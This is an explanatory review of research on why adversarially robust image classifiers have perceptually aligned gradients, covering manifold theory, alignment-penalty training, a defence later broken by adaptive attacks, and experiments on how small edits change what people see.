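The proof uses the approximation f(x + u) − f(x) ≈ ∇f·u, which holds for small noise u. If the entries of u are independent with variance σ², the average of (∇f·u)² is σ²‖∇f‖². If the noise is restricted to off-manifold directions, only the off-manifold part of the gradient contributes, so the average is σ² times the squared length of that part. σ² cancels in the ratio of the two averages, which leaves the second definition.

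If we treat the meaningful pixel in the previous section's 101-pixel example as the only on-manifold direction, the irrelevant pixels account for 25 of the standard model's squared gradient length of 26, so ρ = 25/26 ≈ 0.96. For the aligned model, ρ = 0.

The theorem is useful because it lets researchers study gradients by adding noise. But it is nearly a restatement, since both ratios measure the same split of the same vector, and it can't explain why a trained network would have a small ρ.

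### The gradient of an ideal classifier

Srinivas and colleagues next ask what gradient a classifier ought to have. The Bayes-optimal classifier knows exactly how probable each picture is within each class and turns this into class probabilities with Bayes' rule:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) · p(y) / p(x)

Take the logarithm and differentiate with respect to the pixels. The class frequency p(y) does not depend on the picture, so its derivative is zero:

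∇ₓ log p(y | x) = ∇ₓ log p(x | y) − ∇ₓ log p(x)

The ideal classifier's log-probability gradient is therefore the class-conditional score minus the unconditional score. Because p(x) is the sum of p(j)p(x | j) over all classes j, the unconditional score is an average of the class scores, weighted by the class probabilities:

∇ₓ log p(x) = Σ_j p(j | x) ∇ₓ log p(x | j)

With only cats and dogs, and s for each class's score, this simplifies to

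∇ₓ log p(cat | x) = p(dog | x) · (s_cat − s_dog)

In the gradient of a classifier that tells cats from dogs, anything that makes pictures of both more probable to the same degree cancels out. If an edit leaves grain in the picture that is equally improbable in both classes, even a perfect classifier's gradient does nothing to remove it.

Away from the manifold, an image has zero probability under every class, so the ideal classifier is undefined there. Srinivas and colleagues avoid this problem by using a blurred version of the data distribution, the kind a denoising model represents, which gives every possible image some probability.

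The cancellation leads to their distinction between signal and distractor. Imagine cats and dogs photographed in front of the same variety of backgrounds. A mask marks certain pixels in each picture, and everything outside the mask must be statistically independent of the label. The smallest mask that achieves this contains the signal, here the animal. The rest is the distractor. The distractor's part of the score, d, is the same for every class, so its contribution to the ideal classifier's gradient is

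d − Σ_j p(j | x) d = d − d = 0

because the probabilities add up to 1. The ideal gradient thus lies on what Srinivas and colleagues call the signal manifold and ignores the background. They then hypothesize that people see a gradient as aligned if and only if it lies on the signal manifold.

That last step is less certain than the mathematics, because in real collections of photographs the background often does predict the class. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that with many diverse classes there may be no distractor. The network that turned zebras into horses badly apparently did so because it associated horses with blue sky. If horses in the training set do appear under blue sky more often, then the sky is part of the signal, and an ideal classifier's gradient should add some sky, even though people would hardly say that this makes the animal more like a horse.

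### Three regimes of robustness

To test the account, Srinivas and colleagues trained many ResNet-18 classifiers with varying amounts of robust training, using gradient penalties, random noise, a penalty on changes in output under noise, and L2 adversarial training. For CIFAR-10, they estimated the tangent space with an autoencoder, which compressed each image into 128 numbers and reconstructed it. They then added on-manifold or off-manifold noise and measured how much each classifier's output changed.

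With little or no robust training, the networks responded more strongly to off-manifold noise than to on-manifold noise. As robust training increased, the off-manifold response fell steadily, while the on-manifold response at first stayed about the same. Increasing it further also reduced the on-manifold response, and accuracy fell steeply at the same time. Over this range, the gradient's similarity to the score rose and then declined.

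| Regime | Response to off-manifold noise | Response to on-manifold noise | Accuracy | Gradient's similarity to the score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weak robustness | strong | normal | high | low |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | weak | about normal | still high | highest |
| Excessive robustness | very weak | weak | poor | lower again |

On CIFAR-10, the pattern held for each type of robust training shown and across ten random seeds. For ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 × 64, the experiments covered only adversarial training, and both accuracy and alignment again declined in the most robust networks. The experiments on full-sized ImageNet used existing robust networks, none of them excessively robust, and showed only the rise.

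The peak is the best evidence for the account. The most robust networks don't have the best-aligned gradients, so robustness alone doesn't produce alignment. The peak also suggests avoiding, for image editing, a classifier that lost most of its accuracy in becoming robust.

I'd be more careful about the claim that the manifold explains the rise.

An autoencoder that compresses 3,072 numbers into 128 probably loses most of the fine detail, so "off-manifold" noise may largely mean fine-grained noise. Helland and VanHoudnos's smoothness account also predicts insensitivity to fine-grained noise, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

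### Do logit gradients mean anything?

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) raised a more basic problem in an earlier paper, *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, and they observe that this amount, g(x), may differ from picture to picture. The new logits z_i + g have gradients ∇z_i + ∇g, and ∇g can be anything. For example, if g is 100 times the brightness of the top left pixel, the entry for that pixel in every logit's gradient increases by 100, but the probabilities stay the same for every picture.

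The objection does not extend to log-probabilities. Since

log p_i = z_i − log Σ_j exp(z_j)

adding g to every logit adds g to both terms on the right, and it cancels. The log-probability is the same function of the picture as before, so its gradient is the same too. Gradients of the cross-entropy loss are equally safe, including the ones that Tsipras and colleagues displayed.

Srinivas and Fleuret use a separate trick for the loss, adding a tiny, rapid ripple such as 0.001 · sin(10,000x) for a pixel value x. This changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by 10. Unlike the logit shift, the ripple alters the model's outputs slightly. Robust classifiers are also much less susceptible to it. A gradient penalty penalizes such a ripple heavily, and averaging over noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 would cancel it almost completely, because the noise spans hundreds of its cycles.

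A classifier's predictions put little constraint on its logit gradients, so something else must explain why the gradients ever look meaningful. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest reading each logit as the log of the picture's probability density within that class, up to a constant. The logit's gradient is then the class-conditional score, and it looks meaningful to the extent that this implicit density model resembles the real data. They tested the idea on CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10. Score matching, a training method that pulls the logit gradients towards the data's score, should improve the gradients, and a reversed version should make them worse. They generated pictures by changing a random starting image to raise a logit, then checked how often an independently trained classifier recognized the intended class.

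| Training | Accuracy on real pictures | Generated pictures recognized |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Score matching | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Reversed score matching | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Gradient penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |

The network with reversed score matching was more accurate than the score-matched one, but its generated pictures were far worse, so good predictions do not guarantee useful logit gradients. The gradient penalty did best even though it involved no explicit training on density, and Srinivas and Fleuret could not explain why. None of the generated pictures looked realistic.

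This reading may also explain why Kaur and colleagues got more convincing edits from logits than from the loss. By the score identity, an ideal log-probability gradient lacks the unconditional score, the part that makes an image look more like a photograph in general, while a logit gradient can keep it. Their result is consistent with this explanation, though the comparison wasn't designed to test it.

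The logit shift is a bigger problem for the LPIPS evidence, because Srinivas and colleagues measured gradients before the softmax. For the main CIFAR-10 results, they summed the gradients of all ten logits and compared the total with an unconditional score. Adding the same function g to every logit adds 10∇g to that total without changing any prediction, so the measurement depends on something the predictions don't determine. They found the same pattern when they compared the gradients of single logits with a class-conditional score, but the shift changes those gradients too. The curves still describe how real networks turn out after robust training, but they are weaker evidence that the networks' predictions have moved closer to those of an ideal classifier. A better test would compare the log-probability gradient with the difference between the class-conditional and unconditional scores,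 which the same diffusion models could supply.

### Feature leakage

Shah and colleagues question whether large gradient entries mark the relevant pixels. They ranked each picture's pixels by gradient size, kept only the top or bottom few per cent, and trained new networks on what remained. If large entries mark useful pixels, networks trained on the top-ranked pixels should classify better. For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on ten broad ImageNet classes, the bottom-ranked pixels gave better classification whenever less than 40% of the pixels were kept. For robust networks, the top-ranked pixels were better, and their advantage grew with the training budget.

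The BlockMNIST dataset helps test why some gradients align with human perception, because we know which part of each image determines the class. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One block holds a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other always holds the same meaningless pattern. The digit is on top half of the time. Standard networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the meaningless block almost never changed their predictions. Yet their gradients highlighted both blocks, while robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit.

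Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage, meaning that the gradient for one picture also highlights places where other pictures have their useful features. When they fixed the digit at the top in every picture, the standard networks' gradients stopped highlighting the bottom block. They also proved a version of the effect for an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer and a simplified dataset, in which half of the blocks can hold the signal but only one does in any given picture. They showed that some classifier with the largest possible margin has a gradient that is equally large in every block that could hold the signal and zero in the rest.

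This limits what we can infer about real classifiers from the theory of the ideal one. The meaningless block is a distractor, so an ideal gradient would be zero there, but even a network with 99.99% accuracy on the data has a large gradient in it.

Leakage is arguably less damaging for editing than for explanation. An explanation should point to the digit that is there, but an edit can add something new, so a gradient in the empty block might be the start of a new digit. Whether it is depends on the gradient's pattern, which a ranking by size doesn't show.

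Srinivas and colleagues ran a related experiment on images of a handwritten digit with a distractor, the letter "A", placed at random above or below the digit. They added noise to only the digit or only the letter. The standard network was already somewhat less sensitive to noise on the letter, and the adversarially trained network was much less sensitive to it. This supports the claim that robust training suppresses distractors. But the letter never varied, and ignoring a fixed shape is far easier than ignoring the background of a photograph. The experiment also doesn't explain how adversarial training suppresses the leakage, a question Shah and colleagues had left open.

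### What the theory leaves unproved

Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that the central claim, that robust training makes networks robust off the manifold, has not been proved for neural networks. No one has derived the link between the signal manifold and human perception either. Recent work has used this explanation more often than it has tested it.

Peng, Han and colleagues (2025) come closest to a test in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*. They used image generators trained on faces because the generators' tangent spaces can be calculated, and measured the cosine of the angle between a classifier's loss gradient and its projection onto the tangent space. The squared cosine is the on-manifold share of the gradient, so it equals 1 − ρ when ρ is the exact off-manifold share. A random vector in d dimensions has a cosine of about √(k/d) with a k-dimensional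 tangent space. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, where k is 128 and d is 3,072 pixel values, that would be about 0.2.

Standard classifiers scored only slightly above random vectors. As the generated face changed, the classifier's confidence in the target rose steadily, but the alignment stayed low. The small on-manifold part of the gradient was still enough to steer the generator towards the chosen class, which fits the suspicion that a standard network's noisy gradient contains a useful signal that people can't see. The low alignment confirms the account's description of standard networks, at least for faces, but testing the whole account would require the same measurement on robust networks. Salvatore and colleagues found in 2026 that more robust networks have lower-dimensional regions of high confidence. This is compatible with the account, but it is a different property from alignment.

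Staying on the manifold may not be enough either. In *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) build their editing method on the alignment of robust networks without testing why it occurs. They cite several studies that found adversarial examples on the manifold, which are realistic pictures that a classifier gets wrong although people see nothing wrong with them. A gradient could lie entirely within the tangent space, and so be perfectly aligned according to the equivalence theorem, but still lead to one of these pictures.

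The theorem also covers only vanishingly small noise around a picture on the manifold, while the edits that made these gradients famous used an L2 budget of 40. After the first few steps, the edited picture may no longer lie on the manifold, in which case there is no tangent space at that point and the theorem doesn't apply. Smoothness may explain more about these larger edits, because a gradient that changes slowly stays useful over a longer distance, but the evidence for that still comes mostly from looking at the pictures.

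## Do aligned gradients make a classifier robust?

The evidence so far shows that robust classifiers have aligned gradients. Ganz and colleagues tested the converse. They trained classifiers to have aligned gradients, with no other protection, and measured whether the classifiers resisted small perturbations. They expected the classifiers to be robust, because people can say what would have to change for a dog to look like a cat, and unrelated changes don't fool them.

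### Training for alignment alone

Adversarial training can't settle the question because it produces robustness and alignment together. Ganz and colleagues therefore trained only on unperturbed pictures, so that any robustness had to come from the gradients and not from practice with attacks. Their loss was

L = L_CE(f(x), y) + λ Σ_t [ 1 − cos( ∇ₓ f_t(x), g(x, t) ) ]

L_CE is the cross-entropy loss, f_t is the logit for category t, and the sum covers every category. The reference gradient g(x, t) is a direction in which picture x should change to look more like t. The cosine is 1 when the two directions match and 0 when they are at right angles, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The cosine doesn't depend on length, so the penalty doesn't directly reward small gradients, which can make a classifier robust on their own.

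Nobody knows the true reference gradients, so Ganz and colleagues tried four substitutes. Three of them point from the image x towards a representative r_t of the target category, and are given by g = r_t − x.

- **One image:** r_t is an arbitrary training picture of category t, the same one for every x.
- **Class mean:** r_t is the average of all training pictures of category t.
- **Nearest neighbour:** r_t is the picture of category t closest to x in L2 distance, out of a limited sample.
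- **Score difference:** g is a diffusion model's class-conditional score minus its unconditional score, which is the gradient of an ideal classifier's log-probability.

Computing the score difference requires choosing a noise level. With too much noise, the gradient has little to do with the picture, and with too little, the two scores are almost identical, so the chosen level is in between.

Even the crude references might make a classifier more robust. The function −½‖x − r_t‖² has the gradient r_t − x, so a classifier with these functions as its logits would satisfy the one-image or class-mean penalty exactly. It would label each picture by its nearest representative, so changing its answer would require making the picture more like a different representative. It would also classify photographs poorly, because pixel distance is a bad measure of what a picture shows. The cross-entropy term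 pushes the network away from this solution, so we expect a compromise that gives up some accuracy for some robustness.

### What the penalty achieved

Ganz and colleagues began with an artificial two-dimensional dataset. A small network classified every test point correctly with or without the nearest-neighbour penalty. Under a PGD attack, its accuracy was 75.5% with the penalty and 0% without it, because the penalty had moved the boundary between the categories away from the data.

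On CIFAR-10, they trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean | L2, ε = 0.5 | L-infinity, ε = 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 93.61% | 0% | 0% |
| One image | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Class mean | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Nearest neighbour | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
| Score difference | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
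| Adversarial training, L2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial training, L-infinity | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

All four penalties made the network far more robust than standard training did, but lowered clean accuracy by 12 to 15 percentage points. Ganz and colleagues call the score-based version comparable to adversarial training. That is fair for the L2-trained network, which does better than the score-based one on two of the three measures, but the L-infinity-trained network does better on all three.

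The score-based network kept 30.43% accuracy under L2 perturbations with a budget of 1, while the network adversarially trained with an L2 budget of 0.5 kept 18.81%. Adversarial training with the larger budget would presumably close that gap but reduce clean accuracy somewhat.

They repeated the test on CIFAR-100 and on STL, a ten-class dataset of 96 × 96 images with only 5,000 for training. The L-infinity budget was 8/255 for CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for STL, and the L2 budget was 0.5 for both.

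| Dataset | Training | Clean | L2 | L-infinity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STL | Standard | 82.60% | 0% | 0% |
| STL | Class mean | 70.66% | 58.90% | 33.71% |
| STL | Score difference | 74.79% | 65.96% | 43.53% |
| STL | Adversarial, L2 | 54.99% | 46.04% | 23.33% |
| STL | Adversarial, L-infinity | 54.90% | 46.33% | 28.30% |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 74.36% | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Class mean | 58.89% | 19.94% | 2.78% |
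| CIFAR-100 | Score difference | 55.94% | 29.25% | 8.24% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial, L2 | 58.05% | 30.51% | 8.03% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial, L-infinity | 52.92% | 26.31% | 14.63% |

Much of the large advantage on STL comes from a weak baseline, because adversarial training needs more data than STL provides. The L2 test was also mild, since an STL picture has nine times as many pixel values as a CIFAR-10 picture, and a budget of 0.5 therefore allows an average change per value only a third as large as on CIFAR-10.

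Adding the score-based penalty to adversarial training also improved robustness. With L2 adversarial training on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 60.82% to 61.73% under L2 attacks and from 19.63% to 23.52% under L-infinity attacks, while clean accuracy fell by 1.25 points. With TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, robust accuracy rose by 5.25 points under L2 attacks and 2.24 points under L-infinity attacks, and clean accuracy rose by 1.55 points.

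### Is alignment what makes the difference?

Ganz and colleagues also varied λ. Larger values gave more robust networks and edits that looked more like the target category. But Ganz and colleagues judged the edits by eye, and λ affects other things about a network besides how its edits look.

The score-based results also benefit from a diffusion model, because the penalty passes some of what that model has learned about images on to the classifier. During adversarial training, *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) pulled a classifier's internal features towards those of a diffusion model, which made the classifier's input gradients smaller. Robustness got worse when the features came instead from a classifier with the same architecture, trained on the same noisy pictures. What the diffusion model had learned evidently mattered, even with no penalty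 on the gradient's direction. However, diffusion can't explain all of Ganz and colleagues' results, because the one-image version reached 46.63% under L2 without it.

These experiments also used only small pictures, none larger than 96 × 96. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) used full-sized ImageNet photographs and a Swin Transformer, a more modern kind of network. They tested whether aligning a classifier's gradients makes it robust. They note that Ganz and colleagues' method had brought only small benefits on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Their own reference was much simpler. They trained the network to align its logit gradients with a map of the picture's edges.

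| Training | Clean | Robust, L-infinity 4/255 | Correlation of loss gradient with edges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 84.19% | 0% | −0.44 |
| Edge alignment | 76.80% | 35.02% | +0.39 |
| Gradient-size penalty | 77.78% | 51.58% | +0.57 |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 56.16% | +0.57 |

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues take the 35% as significant evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness. The result shows that changing the direction of the gradients can make a large network much more robust. But an edge map is the same for every target category, so the network can't learn from it what a cat looks like. If such a reference gives this much robustness, the gains from Ganz and colleagues' cruder references may have little to do with the target category either.

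A network could in principle use the logit shift from the previous section to satisfy the edge penalty at the training pictures without changing its predictions. The robust accuracy shows that training did change the predictions. Still, the loss gradient, which the shift can't affect, follows the edges less closely in this network than in the other two robust ones. Attempts to align the loss gradient itself did not work well. Ganz and colleagues' penalty is harder to satisfy with a logit shift because it requires a different gradient for each category.

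Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues (third row of the table) penalized the L1 size of the loss gradient on unperturbed pictures, and got over 90% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training with about 60% of the computation. The penalty didn't specify where the gradients should point, yet they followed the edges in the pictures as closely as those of the adversarially trained network. The method needs smooth activation functions. A ResNet-50 with the usual kinked ones reached only 6.82% robust accuracy, against 30% with smooth ones. Small gradients thus seem to produce both robustness and alignment, and on ImageNet they produce more robustness than aligning the gradients does.

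### Good-looking edits from a weak defence

Inferring that a classifier is robust because its edits look good is different from training it to have aligned gradients. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) made that inference explicit in their "Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis", which holds that a model will be robust if attacks on it typically look meaningful to people.

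The classifier receives each picture as a stack of four copies, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, with random noise, small shifts and changes of colour and contrast. Simple classifiers also make predictions from the network's intermediate layers, because an attack that changes the last layer's prediction often leaves earlier ones unaffected. A rule called CrossMax combines the predictions by subtracting each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, then subtracting each category's highest score across the layers from all of that category's scores. It then takes a middling score, such as the third highest, for each category, so that no single layer can determine the result.

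With a very large budget, an attack turned a pear into two apples by drawing an edge down the middle, and another turned a cloud into the snow on a mountain. Attacks that started from a plain grey image produced recognizable objects. Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255, without adversarial training. The best CIFAR-100 model on the RobustBench leaderboard at the time had 42.67%. The 72% was measured on 128 test images, so it is uncertain by about four points either way, but sampling error turned out to be a minor problem.

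*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) presents attacks designed for this classifier. Its first version, from November 2024, reported near-zero robust accuracy. Fort (2025) showed in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that this result was invalid. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured its budget of 8/255 from the previous round's output instead of the original picture. Fort measured perturbations of about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 23.6/255 after three, and the total could reach 160/255. Zhang and his co-authors acknowledged the mistake.

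They then corrected the attack, and the defence still failed. The corrected paper, which cites Fort's note, reports these results for a network trained with the defence's public code. The attacks stay within 8/255, and a separate program checked the saved pictures for one of the two main attacks.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
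| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, computed with a plain average instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over the random changes | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The problem was gradient masking, which means that adversarial examples exist near a picture but the gradient there doesn't lead towards them. Random noise made the loss surface spiky, and CrossMax made the surface hard to follow. To check the original evaluation, Zhang and colleagues also modified the classifier so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The evaluation found one for only 60% of the pictures.

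When Fort attacked a stronger version of the classifier himself, staying within the budget, it kept over 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100. He calls this figure preliminary and the remaining robustness "non-trivial". The figure is better than the 0% of a standard network but less than half of the 48% originally claimed, so the two sides no longer disagree about much. Fort also argues that some of the successful attacks changed what people see in the images, which is discussed in the next section.

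Zhang and colleagues conclude that interpretable gradients are not a reliable sign of robustness, and the case supports them. They cite Ganz and colleagues on this point, although those results mostly favour the converse. A recognizable edit shows only that one path through pixel space leads to something that looks like the target. No number of such edits can establish robustness, which requires that no short path leads to a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues also mention ME-Net, an earlier defence with the same combination of interpretable perturbations and low robustness.

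The way an edit is constructed can produce the appearance of alignment, which is a further reason for caution. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also edited pictures with CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a caption. An ordinary pixel perturbation towards a caption about Cambridge University produced noise. When they used the same model but added random noise and shifts, and built the perturbation as a sum of patterns at every resolution, recognizable buildings appeared.

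Ganz and colleagues' networks are less likely to have a similar hidden weakness, because a plain ResNet-18 has no random inputs and no CrossMax. Their figures are still only upper bounds.

### Gradient alignment since 2025

Recent papers use "gradient alignment" to mean several different things. *SORA* (2026), which is about faster adversarial training, discusses an older penalty called GradAlign that compares a picture's gradient with the gradient at a slightly noisy copy. High alignment in this sense means that the gradient changes slowly, but the gradient could still look like static.

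Lin, Yeap and Kiringa (2025), in *DeepDefense*, train input gradients to match the network's own internal features at several layers. They report results up to 15.2% better than adversarial training on CIFAR-10 under a strong version of PGD, and report that two other attacks need perturbations 20 to 30 times as large. All of these attacks follow gradients, so gradient masking could produce the same numbers. After the self-ensemble, a claim like this doesn't deserve much confidence until the defence has withstood attacks designed for it.

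*Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses alignment to measure robustness rather than to create it. The method converts a picture and its input gradient into edge maps and scores how well the two overlap. Across 38 models, with ten unlabelled pictures per model, the scores put 83.72% of model pairs in the same order as an attack-based ranking, compared with 50% expected by chance. Agreement was lower, at 73%, for models that answer questions about pictures. Randomly shuffling the gradient entries reduced agreement substantially, so the score depends on where the gradient is strong, not only on its overall statistics.

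This is useful for a quick initial ranking, but Wang and colleagues recommend it only as a first stage before proper attacks. They acknowledge that the theoretical link to robustness is still open. They also compare against attack results, mostly from 50-step PGD. Even 500 steps of ordinary PGD left the self-ensemble with 54% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so a high score and a PGD result could both wrongly indicate robustness.

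## How far can a small edit change what people see?

Researchers who measure robust accuracy assume that no perturbation within the allowed size changes the right answer. Fort questions this. At a lecture in 2024, he showed the audience two pictures altered by L-infinity perturbations of at most 8/255. His self-ensemble had mislabelled a house as "road" and the sea as "mountain". The audience chose from a short list of categories and mostly gave the same answers as the self-ensemble.

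Two hand-picked pictures can't show how often this happens, and a 32 × 32 pixel picture may be ambiguous before anyone edits it. The controlled experiments mostly use larger pictures and different limits on edit size, so we first need a common scale for comparing them.

### Budgets in grey levels

An L2 budget is easier to picture as a change in grey levels, on the 0-to-255 scale. If a perturbation of L2 size ε spreads evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour photograph, every value changes by

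255 · ε / √150,528 ≈ 0.66 · ε grey levels

For an uneven perturbation, the formula gives the root-mean-square change (the square root of the average squared change). The last column of the table compares each budget with 130, the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs.

| L2 budget | Root-mean-square change, in grey levels | Share of the distance between two photographs |
| --- | --- | --- |
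| 3 | 2 | 2% |
| 8 | 5 | 6% |
| 20 | 13 | 15% |
| 30 | 20 | 23% |
| 50 | 33 | 38% |

An L-infinity budget can be measured on the same scale, because if no value moves by more than 8 levels, the root-mean-square change can't exceed 8 either. This limit allows an L2 size of up to about 12 on a photograph with these dimensions, but only 1.7 on a CIFAR-10 picture.

Spreading the budget evenly across the photograph makes an edit least conspicuous. If the edit instead changes each value in a patch by a quarter of the full range, a budget of 30 covers about 69 × 69 pixels, which is a tenth of the photograph and enough room for a small animal's head.

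A perturbation can also be small in that people don't notice it, which is different from having a small norm. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, surveyed 330 people, each of whom judged 50 pictures. These were ten bird photographs, each shown in its original form and in four perturbed copies with L-infinity budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 grey levels. Participants almost always missed the change at 1 level. Most detected it at 4 levels, and over 80% did at 8.

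The participants knew what to look for and had seen examples, so casual viewers would probably notice less. But four out of five pictures were perturbed, so anyone inclined to answer "perturbed" would score well without seeing much. The survey is therefore only rough evidence that changes of 1 or 2 levels are hard to notice and changes of 8 levels are not. It tested whether people noticed a change, and didn't ask them what kind of bird they saw.

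### Every classifier has category changes nearby

There is a mathematical reason to expect that small perturbations can change the category of a picture, whoever or whatever does the classifying. Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, consider every possible picture of n × n pixels with h colour channels and a finite number of brightness levels. A classifier is any rule that assigns each of these pictures to a class. They set aside a class if it contains more than half of all possible pictures, which can be true of at most one. For every other class, and any positive number c, they prove that fewer than a share

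2e^(−2c²)

of its pictures keep their class under every change to 2 + c√h · n pixel values.

For a 224 × 224 colour picture, c = 1.63 makes the share about 1%. The theorem then guarantees that 99% of the pictures in the class can be moved out of it by changing some 634 of their 150,528 values. No value can change by more than 1, so the L2 size of such a change is at most √634 ≈ 25. A second theorem, which accounts for the number of brightness levels, lowers this figure to about 6.3 for 256 levels, or 4 grey levels per value. For comparison, two pictures of random static are about 158 apart in L2 distance.

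The proof treats each possible picture as a point and joins two points if the pictures differ in a single value. Suppose a sizeable share of a class could withstand d such changes. Every picture within d steps of that share would then belong to the class too. But in a space with so many dimensions, adding every point within d steps of a set makes the set enormously larger. The enlarged set would contain more pictures than the whole class, which is a contradiction.

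No universal guarantee could be much stronger as pictures get larger. Dai and Gifford show this with a classifier that checks whether the sum of all pixel values is more than half the maximum. A fixed share of the pictures in one of its classes can withstand a number of changes that also grows in proportion to n.

The theorem also covers human vision if we treat a person as a classifier. Dai and Gifford imagine someone in a room who labels each picture on a screen or leaves it unlabelled, with a stored record so that a repeated picture always gets the same label. Most possible pictures look like static, which the person presumably leaves unlabelled. The labelled pictures are then a minority, so by the theorem nearly every one can lose its label through a small perturbation. They connect this with line drawings. A thin outline can add a parachute to a photograph, or even to static, while changing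 very few pixels, though they acknowledge that such a drawing can still be large in L2.

The theorem covers nearly all possible pictures, but photographs are such a tiny fraction of these that every photograph ever taken could be among the 1% of exceptions, so only experiments can show what happens near real photographs. The guaranteed change may also be from "dog" to no label at all, rather than from "dog" to "cat".

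### What people reported after guided edits

Gaziv and colleagues ran the most direct experiment. They used four ResNet-50 networks to guide the edits, one standard and three adversarially trained with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. For each photograph, each network produced one untargeted edit and eight targeted edits, one towards each of the other Restricted ImageNet categories.

The 119 participants, recruited online, saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a blank grey screen. They then chose one of the nine animal names, with no time limit. Gaziv and colleagues included some trials with a plain circle or triangle to measure how often a participant answered carelessly, and corrected the results for this. Each picture in the analysis was judged by at least two people.

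At a budget of 30, untargeted edits from the guide trained at a budget of 3 changed about 90% of people's answers. Edits from the standard guide had almost no effect. According to a separate estimate in the paper, random noise of the same size doesn't stop people from recognizing the object either. The direction of the perturbation must therefore have made the difference.

The 90% is close to chance, since someone who could make out nothing in the picture and guessed would miss the original category eight times out of nine, or 89% of the time. The result shows that the edits removed the original animal, as far as viewers could tell, but not that they saw a different one.

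The targeted edits are better evidence for that. With a budget of 30, edits made with the guides trained at 3 and 10 led people to choose the intended category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. Edits made with the standard guide didn't make people more likely to choose the intended category.

Gaziv and colleagues also tried editing without a classifier, by blending each photograph with a random photograph of the target category until it reached the same L2 distance. At a budget of 30, the blend still looks mostly like the original. People chose the target category no more often than they did for unedited photographs.

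The targeted edits also worked on pictures where there was no special reason to expect the guide to do well. These results are for the guide trained at 3, with a budget of 30.

| Starting picture | People chose the intended category |
| --- | --- |
| ImageNet photographs of the nine animals | 60% |
| Photographs of the same animals from other sources | 51% |
| Arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media | 55% |
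| Random static | 70% |

Static may give the highest figure because it contains no other object for participants to see instead of the target. Participants also had to pick one of nine animals, so a vague resemblance could be enough for them to choose the target. Gaziv and colleagues note that for some categories, edits that began from static often didn't look convincing.

Edits towards animals outside the nine categories also worked, though less well on average. When edits were directed towards two categories at once, people often split their answers between them, but not perfectly evenly.

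Viewing time made little difference between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so the effect doesn't depend on an extremely short glimpse. The experiment didn't include unlimited viewing.

### How people compare with the guides

Gaziv and colleagues compared people's answers with those of a second network, of the same type as the guide but trained from a different random start. Comparing people with the guide itself would be unfair, because the edits follow the guide's gradient and nobody can compute a gradient through a person's visual system. With the guide trained at 3, people typically needed about twice as much perturbation as the second network for the same share of changed answers.

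With standard networks, very small perturbations fooled the second network, while people hardly responded even at a budget of 30. Adversarial training narrows this gap by making the networks harder to fool and their edits more effective on people. The factor of two therefore depends partly on how robust the second network is.

More robust training didn't always produce a better guide. Gaziv and colleagues looked for the smallest budget at which each guide's targeted effect on people exceeded 10 percentage points. It was 9 for the guide trained at 3 and 11 for the guide trained at 10. The guide trained at 1 was much less effective than either. This pattern resembles the peak in gradient alignment that Srinivas and colleagues found at intermediate robustness, but it is weak support for such a peak because it comes from only three levels of training.

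Gaziv and colleagues call these nearby category changes "wormholes" and leave open whether every photograph has one to every category. A 60% success rate could mean either that some photographs have no nearby perturbation that would make people see, say, a crab, or that such perturbations exist but a ResNet-50 can't find them.

### Is ten times the training budget still small?

The classifier that guided edits best was trained to resist perturbations up to an L2 size of 3, but the main results used a budget of 30. The experiment tests the belief that people's answers stay the same under edits within that budget. It doesn't reveal a failure of the robust classifier, because many edits that large change the image's label.

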